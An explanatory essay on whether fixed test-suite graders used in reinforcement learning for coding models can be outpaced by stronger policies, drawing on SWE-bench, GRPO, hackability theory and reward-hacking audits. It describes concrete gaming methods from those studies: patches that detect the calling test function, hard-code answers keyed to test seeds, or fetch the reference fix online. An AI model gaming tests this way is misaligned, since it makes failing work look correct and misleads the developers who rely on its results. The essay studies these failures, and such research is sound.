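# Are test-suite graders for code fixed, and can a stronger model outpace them?

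## How code is graded in training, and the claim that the grader cannot be outpaced

A coding model is a language model that writes and edits software. It learns most of what it knows from existing text and code, but developers now put a growing share of the effort into reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model being trained, called the *policy*, attempts a task. A *grader* gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For code, the grader is usually a *test suite*, a set of programs that run the submitted code and report pass or fail. A reward that comes from an automatic check like this, with no learned score in it, is a *verifiable reward*.

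The grader could also be another language model. An *LLM judge* reads or uses the submitted work and gives a verdict or a score. A policy trained against a judge for long enough tends to find bad work that scores well. This concern grows with the *capability gap*, the difference in skill between the policy and its grader. People often assume that tests avoid the problem because a test suite has no skill for a stronger model to surpass.

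### One training step

*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is an open recipe for training a coding agent, and it uses the usual loop. The model being trained receives an issue (a bug report or feature request in ordinary language) and a repository (the files of a software project). It works inside a Docker container, an isolated environment with the project already installed, where it can run shell commands, view and edit files, and submit its work. It can read the code, make a change, run some tests, see what broke and try again. In the example runs that Song and colleagues collected from other models, most of the solved tasks took 20 to 60 such turns.

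When the model submits its work, the system extracts a patch, which is the difference between the old files and the new ones. It applies the patch to the original repository and runs the tests. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, so a patch that passes 99 out of 100 tests gets 0.

What happens to that number next depends on the algorithm. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes a common one, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy makes a group of attempts at the same problem, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and each attempt *i* with reward *r* gets an "advantage":

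*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The algorithm then makes the passing attempts more probable and the failing ones less probable, within limits that keep any single update small. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the tests provide no training signal.

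That formula doesn't include the content of the patch, so a patch that passes for a bad reason gets the same +1.73 as one that passes because it is right. The quality of the training signal therefore depends on how well the tests distinguish the two.

### From pull request to grader

The tests for repository tasks mostly come from the project's own history. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its tasks from merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers have reviewed and accepted. It includes those that resolved an issue and also changed the project's test files. SWE-bench is a benchmark for evaluating finished models, but training sets are built in much the same way.

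The training set SWE-Gym includes a task called pydantic-8650. Pydantic is a Python library that checks data against declared types, and the issue asks that one of those types, NameEmail, validate from JSON, a common text format for data. To make a task from the code change that resolves such an issue, the builder first separates the edits to test files, called the *test patch*, from the remaining edits, called the *fix patch*, gold patch or *reference solution*. The fix patch is the accepted fix, and both the tests and other attempts can be compared against it.

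The builder then rewinds the repository to just before the change, adds the test patch and runs the tests, then applies the fix patch and runs them again. Tests that fail on the first run and pass on the second are called *fail-to-pass* tests, and they are used to check whether a patch resolves the issue. Tests that pass both times are called *pass-to-pass* tests, and they are used to catch patches that break something else. The builder discards any candidate with no fail-to-pass test. Jimenez and colleagues also removed tasks whose tests call functions or classes introduced by the fix, since nobody could guess the names. They started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and finished with 2,294 tasks. The median task runs 51 tests in addition to its fail-to-pass tests.

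Developers have since automated most of this. The Qwen team, which builds Alibaba's language models, describes its pipeline in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). For each task, the pipeline produces a container and a single script, whose pass or fail result is the reward. The script must fail on the broken repository and pass on the repaired one, and a software agent reworks it until it does. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes the official SWE-bench service, which grades attempts mechanically. It applies the model's patch and the test patch to a stored snapshot of the repository, then runs the suite in a standard container. A partial fix, a fix that breaks another feature and a missing patch all count as failures.

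This validation shows that the tests can distinguish the code before the accepted fix from the code after it, but it shows very little about the thousands of other patches that a policy may submit over a training run. The suite can also be narrower than the project's own. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request modified, so a patch can pass even if it breaks behaviour that other test files cover.

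### How a test suite gets it wrong

A *false positive* is a wrong solution that the grader accepts. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of the SWE-Gym tasks, examined seven distinct patches that passed the tests for one bad case, pydantic-8650, and classed five as false positives. The mistakes are often ordinary. For example, *SWE-Bench+* (2024) describes passing patches that contain only part of the needed if-else logic and miss edge cases that the reference solution handles.

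A *false negative* is a correct solution that the grader rejects. One SWE-Gym test requires the error message to read "No policy is associated with the given resource", which the issue never gives. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* also tracked a test of exact wording during GRPO training. Over six visits to the task, 8 attempts earned the reward and 15 others failed only that test. Without the check on the message's wording, 11 of those 15 passed, so on this task training penalised more attempts for their wording than it rewarded.

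*Reward hacking* means earning the reward without doing what the task intended. The Qwen team treats it as a special kind of false positive. Ordinary false positives come from tests that check too little, whereas in reward hacking the agent exploits a leak, for instance by fetching the original fix from the internet. A fetched fix is correct code, so comparing it with the reference solution would not reveal the problem, which is how the policy obtained it. Any count of exploitation therefore has to include correct solutions obtained illegitimately as well as wrong solutions that pass.

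Developers often base the reward on *hidden tests*, which the policy never sees. An agent prompt in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) includes the warning that "not all tests are visible to you in the repository".

### The claim and its premises

To *outpace* a grader is to raise the share of rewarded attempts that are wrong or illegitimate by becoming more capable while the grader stays as it was. The claim that a policy cannot do this to a test suite rests on three premises:

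1. The grader is a fixed program.
2. It has no learned part.
3. It decides by running code, so skill gives the policy no means of persuading it.

These claims are supposed to imply that the capability gap, which matters for judges, does not determine how much a policy exploits a code grader. On this view, a weak code grader may still reward bad work, but it won't reward a larger share of it merely because the policy has improved.

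This argument is a reconstruction, since none of the works below argues from all three premises to the conclusion. The premises appear one or two at a time, usually as a passing reason for an engineering choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) comes fairly close to the full argument. It explains that DeepSeek-R1 does without a learned model that scores each step of the reasoning because maths and code have deterministic answers to check against, and because a step-scoring model would introduce reward hacking of its own. This contrasts tests with learned scores but doesn't address what happens as the policy gets stronger.

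The best-known wording of the claim comes from *2025 LLM Year in Review* by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. He described the year's main advance as training against "objective (non-gameable) reward functions", which he said allowed laboratories to run reinforcement learning for much longer than before. In a 2024 passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Karpathy had complained that training on human preferences has to stop early because the model soon learns to game the reward model. The same passage lists rewriting Java code in Python, along with summarising an article and telling a joke, among the tasks for which an objective reward is hard to find. So in 2024 he did not assume that a task could be graded objectively just because it involved code. Whether a coding task has a non-gameable reward presumably depends on the task and on who wrote the checks.

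DeepSeek had already said something similar about tests. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes grading answers to LeetCode problems, which are short programming exercises, by running test cases, and calls such rule-based checking "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". A month later, *DeepSeek-R1* gave two reasons for not using learned reward models on reasoning tasks: they are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the whole process. The second reason is close to the first premise in reverse, since a learned grader needs updating as the policy changes and a set of test cases supposedly doesn't.

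DeepSeek's training schedule fits what it wrote. It trained R1-Zero, the first version of the model, for 10,400 steps on rule-based rewards alone, and the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The final reinforcement stage of R1 lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used rewards from a learned preference model only in the last 400, because it had found that using them for longer may lead to reward hacking. This is decent evidence that a laboratory could train far longer against rules than against a learned score. The evidence is weaker for code, because the AIME result concerns maths, where a checker only has to compare a final number.

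*Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It replaces the reward model with a function that returns 10 for a verifiably correct answer and 0 for anything else. The team also tried adding the reward model's score, but dropped it because the results got worse and noisier. That decision is little evidence about gaming. The paper is also limited evidence about code, since the team trained on maths and on instructions with checkable constraints, and left more complex verifiers, including code execution, to later work. Even with these simpler verifiers, the model's average score across evaluations usually fell as training moved it further from its starting point, which the paper calls overoptimization.

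*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's result, states the general view that simple accuracy rewards leave little room for unintended optimization. It also notes that rules can fail in corner cases, and that one group had turned to language models to cover those.

### The claim at its strongest

The claim that the grader cannot be outpaced is stronger without the assumption that tests are complete, which pydantic-8650 is enough to disprove. The claim depends instead on the assumption that greater skill does not help a policy pass the tests with bad work.

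There is a real case that a test-suite grader cannot be outpaced. If a policy adds a comment to its patch saying that the code handles every edge case, an LLM judge may give the comment some weight, but the Python interpreter ignores it. A more capable writer can also produce a more confident explanation, a tidier layout or a more plausible excuse for a missing feature, but none of these changes the value that a function returns. A learned reward model must also score every text, including texts quite unlike its training examples (DeepSeek's helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers), and a policy trained to get high scores could easily start producing such texts.

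Greater skill also makes it easier to pass the tests with correct code. In an invented example, a weak policy makes 100 attempts, of which 10 are right and pass and 5 are wrong but pass, so a third of its rewarded attempts are bad. A stronger policy makes 100 attempts and gets 60 right, with 5 wrong ones still passing. The bad share falls to one in thirteen, even though the test suite has the same flaws and the capability gap between policy and grader has grown. If this pattern holds, an imperfect test suite should look more trustworthy as the policy improves.

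*The Verification Horizon* rejects the claim that the grader cannot be outpaced, but it offers perhaps the most useful support for it. The paper argues, partly from the Qwen team's own experiments, that no fixed reward function stays effective as the policy improves. Yet when it compares types of grader, it calls unit tests "scalable and relatively robust" and says their weakness is how little of the user's intent they cover. It describes LLM judges as "vulnerable to exploitation by a strengthening model". This contrast comes close to supporting the claim, although "relatively" leaves open how much optimization pressure a test suite can withstand.

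Being fixed cannot be what sets tests apart from a judge model, because a judge whose weights never change is fixed too. The difference has to lie in the other two premises, that tests have no learned part and that they rely on running code. How well those premises support the claim depends on the task. DeepSeek was writing about LeetCode exercises and programming competitions, and Karpathy's examples were "math/code puzzles". In such tasks the policy submits text and has no access to the machine that grades it. A policy working on a repository has a shell, so it can run code as well. Song and colleagues left the network on in their containers so that the agent could install packages, and they disabled two commands for reading the project's history because the agent could have used them to look up the reference solution.

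## What "fixed" and "outpaced" can mean

People who call a test suite a fixed program could mean at least four things:

- *Repeatable*: the same code always gets the same verdict.
- *Frozen during a run*: nobody changes the grader while a policy trains against it.
- *Frozen between runs*: the next policy trains against the same grader as the last one.
- *Accurate*: the grader accepts exactly the programs that its designers wanted it to accept.

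Only accuracy guarantees that a grader never rewards wrong code, and a grader isn't necessarily accurate just because nobody edits its tests. Each of the first four graders in the invented examples below has exactly one of the properties.

| Grader | Repeatable | Frozen during a run | Frozen between runs | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An incomplete suite that engineers keep rewriting for speed, without altering any verdict | Yes | No | No | No |
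| An incomplete suite with a test that sometimes times out, which engineers replace before the next run | No | Yes | No | No |
| An incomplete suite with a test that sometimes times out, in which half the tests start only midway through every run | No | No | Yes | No |
| A perfect suite that engineers update whenever the customer changes the requirements, even mid-run | No | No | No | Yes |
| An LLM judge with unchanging weights and no randomness in its output | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

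A language model normally picks its words partly at random, but developers can turn that randomness off. A judge model with unchanging weights can then be fixed in every sense except that its accuracy can still vary.

### Three ways to be outpaced

"Outpaced" is ambiguous too. It could mean that the policy gets more wrong programs past the grader. This is close to the earlier definition, which uses the share of rewarded attempts that are wrong rather than a count. It could also mean that the policy makes errors the grader can't detect, or that all its programs pass, so the policy can no longer learn from the reward.

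The recognition problem is clearest with LLM judges. *Gaia2* (2026), a paper presenting a benchmark for language-model agents, describes training an agent against a verifier that included an LLM judge. The agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its outputs until the judge accepted bad work. Adding a style check stopped the exploit in follow-up experiments.

A stronger policy can't enlarge a test suite's blind spots just by writing more difficult code. If a date function fails on 29 February and the suite has no test for that day, the suite misses the bug no matter who wrote the function or how tangled the surrounding code is, whereas a judge might spot the bug in ten plain lines and miss it in two hundred convoluted ones. The policy can still produce more of its errors inside the blind spots that were there from the start.

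If a reward no longer helps a model improve, that doesn't show that the tests are bad. *The Verification Horizon* lists this "signal saturation" alongside reward hacking as a result of optimising a policy against an imperfect grader, but the reward from a perfect test suite also saturates once every attempt is correct. The developer then needs harder tasks. If every attempt passes even though some are wrong, the rewards look the same, but the developer needs better tests.

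### A model of what passes

This section separates what the suite accepts from what the policy submits. For a given task, let *A* be the set of programs that the suite accepts and *C* the set that meets the intent. Let *E* be the set of false positives, which are the programs in *A* but not in *C*. Programs in *C* but not in *A* are false negatives.

If developers freeze the suite and the environment it runs in, *A* stops changing. If the intent stays the same too, so does *E*. However, the policy's probability of landing in *E* can still change, since the whole purpose of training is to change which programs the policy writes. The share of rewards that go to wrong programs is

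bad share = P(*E*) / [P(*A* and *C*) + P(*E*)]

Here are three invented policies facing the same frozen suite, which for simplicity accepts every correct program:

| Policy | Correct | Wrong but passing | Total passing | Bad share of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 3% | 33% | 9.1% |
| Stronger, with more wrong passes | 60% | 12% | 72% | 16.7% |
| Stronger, with fewer wrong passes | 80% | 2% | 82% | 2.4% |

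The bad share rises when wrong passes grow by a larger factor than right passes. Between the weak policy and the one with 60% correct, right passes double while wrong passes quadruple. If wrong passes had only doubled, to 6%, twice as many wrong programs would have passed the suite, but the bad share would have stayed at 9.1%. The bad share can therefore rise, fall or stay the same while the suite is frozen.

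Training can also amplify a small probability of landing in *E*, even though *E* itself doesn't change. If the attempts are independent, a policy with a 3% chance of landing in *E* does so at least once in about 39% of groups of 16 attempts, and a policy with a 12% chance does so in about 87%. Training can then reinforce whatever habit produced the wrong pass.

A correct fix that the policy fetched from the internet would fall inside *C*. To count the reward for an illegitimate attempt like this as bad, we have to treat the members of these sets as whole attempts, including the steps that led to the code.

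### Why some wrong programs nearly always pass

This matters only if *E* is not empty, since the policy cannot reach an empty set. A finite number of tests usually leaves *E* large. Suppose a function takes a whole number from 0 to 255 and must return yes or no, and the suite checks 20 of those 256 inputs. The other 236 outputs can be anything, so 2²³⁶ input-output behaviours pass, or roughly 10⁷¹, and exactly one of them is right.

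Testing every input is often impractical. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. It has 2⁵⁴ possible input pairs, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...".

Dijkstra presented this as a corollary of his argument about black boxes, mechanisms that a tester examines only through their inputs and outputs. His remedy was to use the program's internal structure, and later in the same notes he proved a short search loop correct by reasoning through its steps. A reward based only on tests ignores that structure. He also observed that the multiplier would perform only a tiny fraction of the possible multiplications in its lifetime, and that we want all of them to be right because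 we don't know in advance which ones we'll need. A frozen suite uses the same few inputs throughout training, so a policy can earn the full reward by getting only those right.

Tests can sometimes prove that code is correct. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a newsletter article about Dijkstra's remark, points out that if a function has a finite number of possible inputs, a tester can prove it correct by trying them all. The yes-or-no function would need 256 tests. *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), by John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart, goes further and proves that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. The proof depends on the paper's definitions of a reliable and valid test, and its practical value depends on showing that a real test is reliable, which the usual before-and-after check on a training task doesn't do.

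Rice's theorem, from computability theory, sets a more general limit. It concerns semantic properties, which are properties of what a program does, such as returning the right total for every list of numbers. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. *The Verification Horizon* cites the theorem to support its claim that reliable verification keeps receding as the policy grows stronger.

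That is more than the theorem supports. The theorem rules out a perfect grader for arbitrary programs, but it has no term for the strength of a policy. It also doesn't prevent a correct verdict on a particular program, as Dijkstra's proof about his loop illustrates. It doesn't even imply that *E* contains anything. A grader could accept only programs that come with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Its *E* would be empty if the formal specification matched the intent, but it would also reject every correct program that came without a proof. For ordinary test suites, the reason to expect a non-empty *E* is that they check too few inputs.

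### When optimising an imperfect reward is safe

A non-empty *E* doesn't by itself mean that training will go badly. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied when optimising a proxy, a stand-in for the reward that the designer really wants, could make a policy worse. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if some pair of policies, π and π′, comes out in opposite orders:

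*J*(true, π) > *J*(true, π′) and *J*(proxy, π) < *J*(proxy, π′)

Here *J* is a policy's average total reward. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward, and the two rewards are *unhackable*.

An incomplete proxy can pass this test. In their example, a robot should clean three equally important rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, a plan that earns more proxy reward is never worse for the owner than one that earns less. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because the robot earns more proxy reward by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, which would be better for the owner.

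The robot in this example has only eight possible plans. Skalse and colleagues argue that for any finite set of policies, some unhackable proxy ranks the policies differently from the true reward and still distinguishes some of them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this theorem needs an extra condition, which excludes some degenerate sets. A set of two policies is one example, because any proxy that distinguishes them either agrees with the true order or reverses it.

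The result is much more restrictive for larger sets. If the set contains an open set of policies (roughly, some policy together with every small adjustment to its probabilities), an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is constant. For example, suppose one policy always submits the same program from *E* and so always passes the tests. Another submits a correct program 99% of the time and a broken one otherwise, so it passes 99% of the time. The test reward is higher for the first policy, even though that policy never submits a correct program.

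The theorem may not cover a real coding model. A neural network has far fewer adjustable numbers than there are situations it could meet, so the policies it can represent presumably form a thin slice of all policies that contains no open set. For infinite sets of that kind, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows an interesting unhackable pair and another that doesn't. Even where a reward is hackable, a search may never reach the bad policy, and they write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". *The Verification Horizon* nonetheless cites their work when it calls reward hacking "an inevitable consequence" of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective. That may be true of coding agents, but it would take experiments to show it.

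This formal notion also differs from outpacing. The three invented policies are correct 30%, 60% and 80% of the time and pass 33%, 72% and 82% of the time, so the tests rank them in the right order. Yet the share of passing solutions that are wrong nearly doubles from the first policy to the second, from 9% to 17%. The tests would misrank a fourth policy that was, for example, correct 55% of the time and wrong but passing another 20%. It would pass 75% of the time and rank above the second policy, which is correct more often.

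A later definition leaves even more room for this. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition to say that such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the weak policy is the reference and training against the tests ends at the policy with 60% correct, there is no hacking under this definition, even though one reward in six goes to a wrong program.

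### Honest mistakes and programs that only need to pass

Most of the 10⁷¹ passing behaviours from the yes-or-no example matter little in practice, because people would almost never write programs that behave that way. A programmer checking whether a number is even doesn't get 20 inputs right and answer the rest at random. Test suites can rely on this, and mutation testing does so explicitly. The tester makes small changes to a program, such as swapping one arithmetic operator for another. If an altered copy, called a *mutant*, behaves differently from the original but still passes, the suite needs another test.

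The method assumes that a competent programmer who understands the task writes a program that is either correct or close to correct (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980, *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*). This is called the *competent programmer hypothesis*. Under this assumption, the tests only have to rule out incorrect programs that are close to a correct one. Budd and colleagues conclude that a program that passes is either correct or "pathological", meaning that it doesn't come from a competent programmer with a good understanding of the task.

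The assumption can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Budd and colleagues studied decision tables, simple programs in which rules match combinations of yes-or-no conditions to actions. With 20 conditions there are about a million possible inputs, but if the table has 10 rules, at most 400 well-chosen tests are needed to distinguish the right table from all the allowed alternatives. This guarantee requires, among other restrictions, that no two rules prescribe the same actions. Without that restriction, they found eight inputs that eliminate every mutant of one table but don't distinguish it from a second table, which differs from it on another input.

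They also tried the method on 25 real errors in 11 programs. An expert who already knew the errors looked for test data on which the faulty program gave correct answers while its mutants failed, and he managed to hide five of them. They deliberately chose this as a worst case, and they note that ordinary use might well have caught those five. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (Stein, Herbold and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to recreate real bugs through chains of small mutations. It concludes that the hypothesis seems to be true, but that mutation testing lacks important kinds of change needed to produce realistic bugs.

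None of this work on mutation testing studies policies trained by reinforcement learning, so applying the hypothesis to them is an inference. The hypothesis describes people who are trying to write correct code and sometimes slip. A policy in training is rewarded for passing the tests, so a program that is nowhere near correct earns as much as a correct one if both pass. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives a simple example in which a grader that treats printed output as evidence of correctness can reward code that never implements the required function. A suite that reliably catches human slips may therefore miss incorrect programs that a policy learns to write because they pass.

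The difference may be small in practice. A policy starts from a lot of human code, so its early mistakes probably look like human ones, and on many tasks the easiest way to pass is to write the right program. But a model can look for members of *E* directly. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) uses an attacker to write wrong patches that pass the tests of real training tasks. For each of 542 short Python problems, *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) gives a language model the problem, a correct solution and, in one setting, the basic tests. It asks the model for a program that passes the basic tests but fails at least one test in a stronger hidden suite. The hidden suite is also finite, so it can confirm that a program belongs to *E* but can't show that *E* is empty.

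## Whether stronger models beat a test suite that never changes

When a weaker and a stronger model were both asked to get wrong patches past the same fixed test suites, the stronger one succeeded more often. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* reports this test on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a part of SWE-bench that human reviewers screened for quality. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got a wrong patch past the tests on 22.4% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a later and stronger model, did so on 57.8%.

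So skill can help a model pass tests with bad work. But both models were told to cheat, which a policy in training normally isn't. Experiments without that instruction give much less consistent results.

### Attacking the same 49 tasks

For each task, the attacker received the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, labelled as the fix it must not write. It then proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. Some of the successful patches were crude. For a Django issue about web responses that contain binary data, one patch returns the word "memoryview" whatever the data are. A patch to the astronomy library astropy checks which function called it and behaves differently only for the two test functions.

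An attacker that tries to write a wrong patch sometimes writes a correct one, so the audit compared each passing patch with the reference solution. It first looked for patches whose changed lines matched the reference's apart from spacing, comments and similar trivia. For the rest, another model wrote a short script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and the audit ran this script on both versions. A task counted as hackable if at least one passing patch gave a different result from the reference solution. Sonnet 4 had passing patches on 14 of 49 tasks (28.6%), but on three of them it had only reproduced the reference solution, which leaves 11 hackable tasks (22.4%).

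| Attacker | Saw 30 lines of the fix | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input from the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs, which agreed closely when the attacker saw the fix (28, 29 and 28 tasks).

A result that differs from the reference solution's can still be correct, because the reference solution may do things the issue never asked for. The last column therefore counts a task only if the results differ on an input that the issue describes. This cuts both rates by more than half, but the stronger attacker still succeeds on about 2.7 times as many tasks as the weaker one.

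Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0% when it didn't see the 30 lines of the reference solution. A policy in training doesn't usually see any of that solution. We can't compare the 32.0% with Sonnet 4's 22.4%, because Sonnet 4 always saw the lines. Without them, 28 of Sonnet 5.5's 91 passing patches were the accepted fix itself, against 6 of 141 when it saw the lines and knew what to avoid. It may have remembered the fixes from its training data, or the shortest passing patch may be the right one when a fix is small. The second explanation would be good news for test suites, since a model looking for an easy pass would often solve the task.

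All 49 tasks come from two projects, Django and astropy, and both attackers come from one company. Two attackers are enough to show that the rate depends on the attacker, but too few to show how it grows with skill.

### Models that try to solve the task

An attack rate is the share of tasks on which a model can get a wrong patch accepted if it tries. The share of rewards that goes to wrong patches depends on how often a model gets a wrong patch accepted when it is supposed to be solving the task, and the older evidence on this points the other way.

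Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, sampled solutions from models of different strength on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems with few tests each. They then ran the passing solutions against HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have many more tests for the same problems. Passing solutions from weaker models failed the extra tests more often. The relationship was close to linear and held across several model families, although a subset of problems with poor tests accounted for most of it. The mistakes they examined were ordinary ones. For example, a function meant to return the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers, and the original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers.

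In this experiment, a fixed test suite looked more trustworthy when the models were stronger. But the experiment only sampled from the models and did not train them against the tests.

Stroebl and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens when a developer keeps sampling until something passes. Suppose each attempt at a problem is right and passes with probability *p*, and is wrong but passes with probability *f*. If the attempts are independent, and the suite accepts every right one, the chance that the first passing attempt is right is

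*p* + (1 − *p* − *f*)*p* + (1 − *p* − *f*)²*p* + … = *p* / (*p* + *f*)

Each term is the chance that a given number of attempts fail and the next one is right. With *p* = 0.05 and *f* = 0.02, the terms add up to 0.05/0.07, or about 71%. There is a 64% chance that at least one attempt has passed after 14 tries, and it is almost certain after 100, but the first attempt to pass has the same 71% chance of being right whenever it comes. The other 29% is the bad share, *f*/(*p* + *f*).

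A better model can raise this ceiling, but more computing power can't. If *p* rises to 0.5 and *f* stays at 0.02, the ceiling rises to 96%. A strong model that is right more than 71% of the time on its first attempt beats the weak model, however many attempts the weak model gets.

Over a whole set of problems, more sampling can even do harm. Stroebl and colleagues found that easy problems are solved within a few attempts, and the harder ones left over are more likely to end in a false positive. When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested, even if computing was free.

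Developers use this kind of sampling to build training data, keeping only the attempts that pass. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* examined one such collection from SWE-smith, a project in which agents repair bugs that the project's developers inserted. The collection contains 5,016 trajectories (step-by-step records of an agent's work), and its developers used it to train an open model. They kept each trajectory because its patch passed the tests, so the tests acted as the reward.

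The audit tested the patches from 873 of these trajectories, one per task, and 19.4% behaved differently from the reference solution on a case that the issue describes. A language model then reviewed these patches and classified 60 of them, or 6.9% of the 873, as wrong fixes that the tests had rewarded. It classified most of the rest as harmless differences. A second model reviewed the same cases without seeing the first model's verdicts. The rate is 6.4% if we count only the patches that both models classified as wrong, and 10.5% if we count those that at least one did. No person labelled any of the cases. In a second training set, R2E-Gym, the figure was 5.4%.

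Some of the wrong fixes exploited the tests. One patch checked for the random seeds that the tests use and returned the answers from a hard-coded table. Such patches may be rare, but this one appeared without anyone asking for an exploit.

The audit also covered passing patches from five of the highest-scoring models on DeepSWE, a benchmark from 2026. It confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344, or 0.9%, whereas a deliberate attack by Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 9 of the benchmark's 112 tasks. The 0.9% is a lower bound, because the audit counted a patch as wrong only if its behaviour differed and three model reviews agreed. TestJack, another audit cited in the first, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts, but it used different models and a different rule for confirming errors. The estimates are so far apart that it is hard to say whether strong models rarely pass tests with wrong code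 or the audits just use different standards.

### Random errors and standing errors

Training changes *p* and *f*, so we can't use the ceiling on resampling to predict where a training run will end up. Whether the bad share grows during training depends partly on whether the grader's mistakes are random.

Suppose a grader flips each verdict at random with probability *q*. A right attempt earns the reward with probability 1 − *q* and a wrong one with probability *q*, so the gap between their average rewards is

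(1 − *q*) − *q* = 1 − 2*q*

This is positive whenever *q* is below 50%. At *q* = 20%, right attempts earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2. A wrong program that passes once by luck will probably fail the next time, so over many attempts training still favours right programs. The noise narrows the gap, which slows learning.

A false positive in a frozen suite doesn't average out like this. The earlier date function that fails on 29 February earns the full reward every time, so it always scores the same as a correct one. If all 16 programs in a group are wrong but one passes, that program gets an advantage of about +3.9, which pushes the policy strongly towards it. Two graders with the same number of errors can therefore affect training quite differently.

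Even so, the bad share may not grow. Suppose an idealised policy stores a separate probability for every program. Each training step multiplies each probability by *e*^(*ηr*), where *r* is the reward and *η* the size of the step, then rescales them to add up to 1. Every passing program has *r* = 1, so the probabilities of right and wrong ones grow by the same factor, and the bad share stays at 9.1%. The weak policy from the earlier table, with 30% right and 3% wrong but passing, moves towards about 91% right and 9% wrong, with almost every program passing by the end.

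What a neural network learns on one task, by contrast, carries over to others. If a habit earns wrong rewards on many tasks, it can spread.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by planting errors in a checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and using it to train two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. Random errors only delayed learning, whether the checker rewarded 20% of wrong answers or rejected half of the right ones. Consistent errors did more damage. When the checker also accepted close but wrong answers, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, and real accuracy levelled off below what training with an error-free checker achieved.

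The worst case was a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python". The models learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result, and their real accuracy fell almost to zero. A checker that accepted any answer containing "Certainly" only caused accuracy to level off, because the models began their answers with the word and still did mostly correct arithmetic. Egashira and colleagues conclude that the initial error rate doesn't predict the outcome, since training can collapse even when false positives are very rare at the start.

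These checkers were fixed programs with no learned part, yet the policies learned to get more wrong answers past them, and doing so took little skill. But the errors were artificial and the task was arithmetic, so the results show that this can happen with a fixed grader, not whether it happens with ordinary test suites.

### Training on weak tests and on stronger ones

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran a similar comparison with errors already present in a real test suite. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main questions and thresholds before collecting the data. The main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, has 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is very small by current standards. Zhang trained it with GRPO on 250 MBPP problems for 400 steps, five times with each of two rewards. One reward came from the original tests, about three per problem,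 and the other came from roughly 105 extra tests per problem that replaced the originals. Everything else was the same.

On 292 problems that neither version had trained on, the models trained on the stronger tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher than those trained on the weak tests. The upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance. The weak tests inflated the reward on the training problems by 8.37 points, but this barely affected the models' ability to solve new ones.

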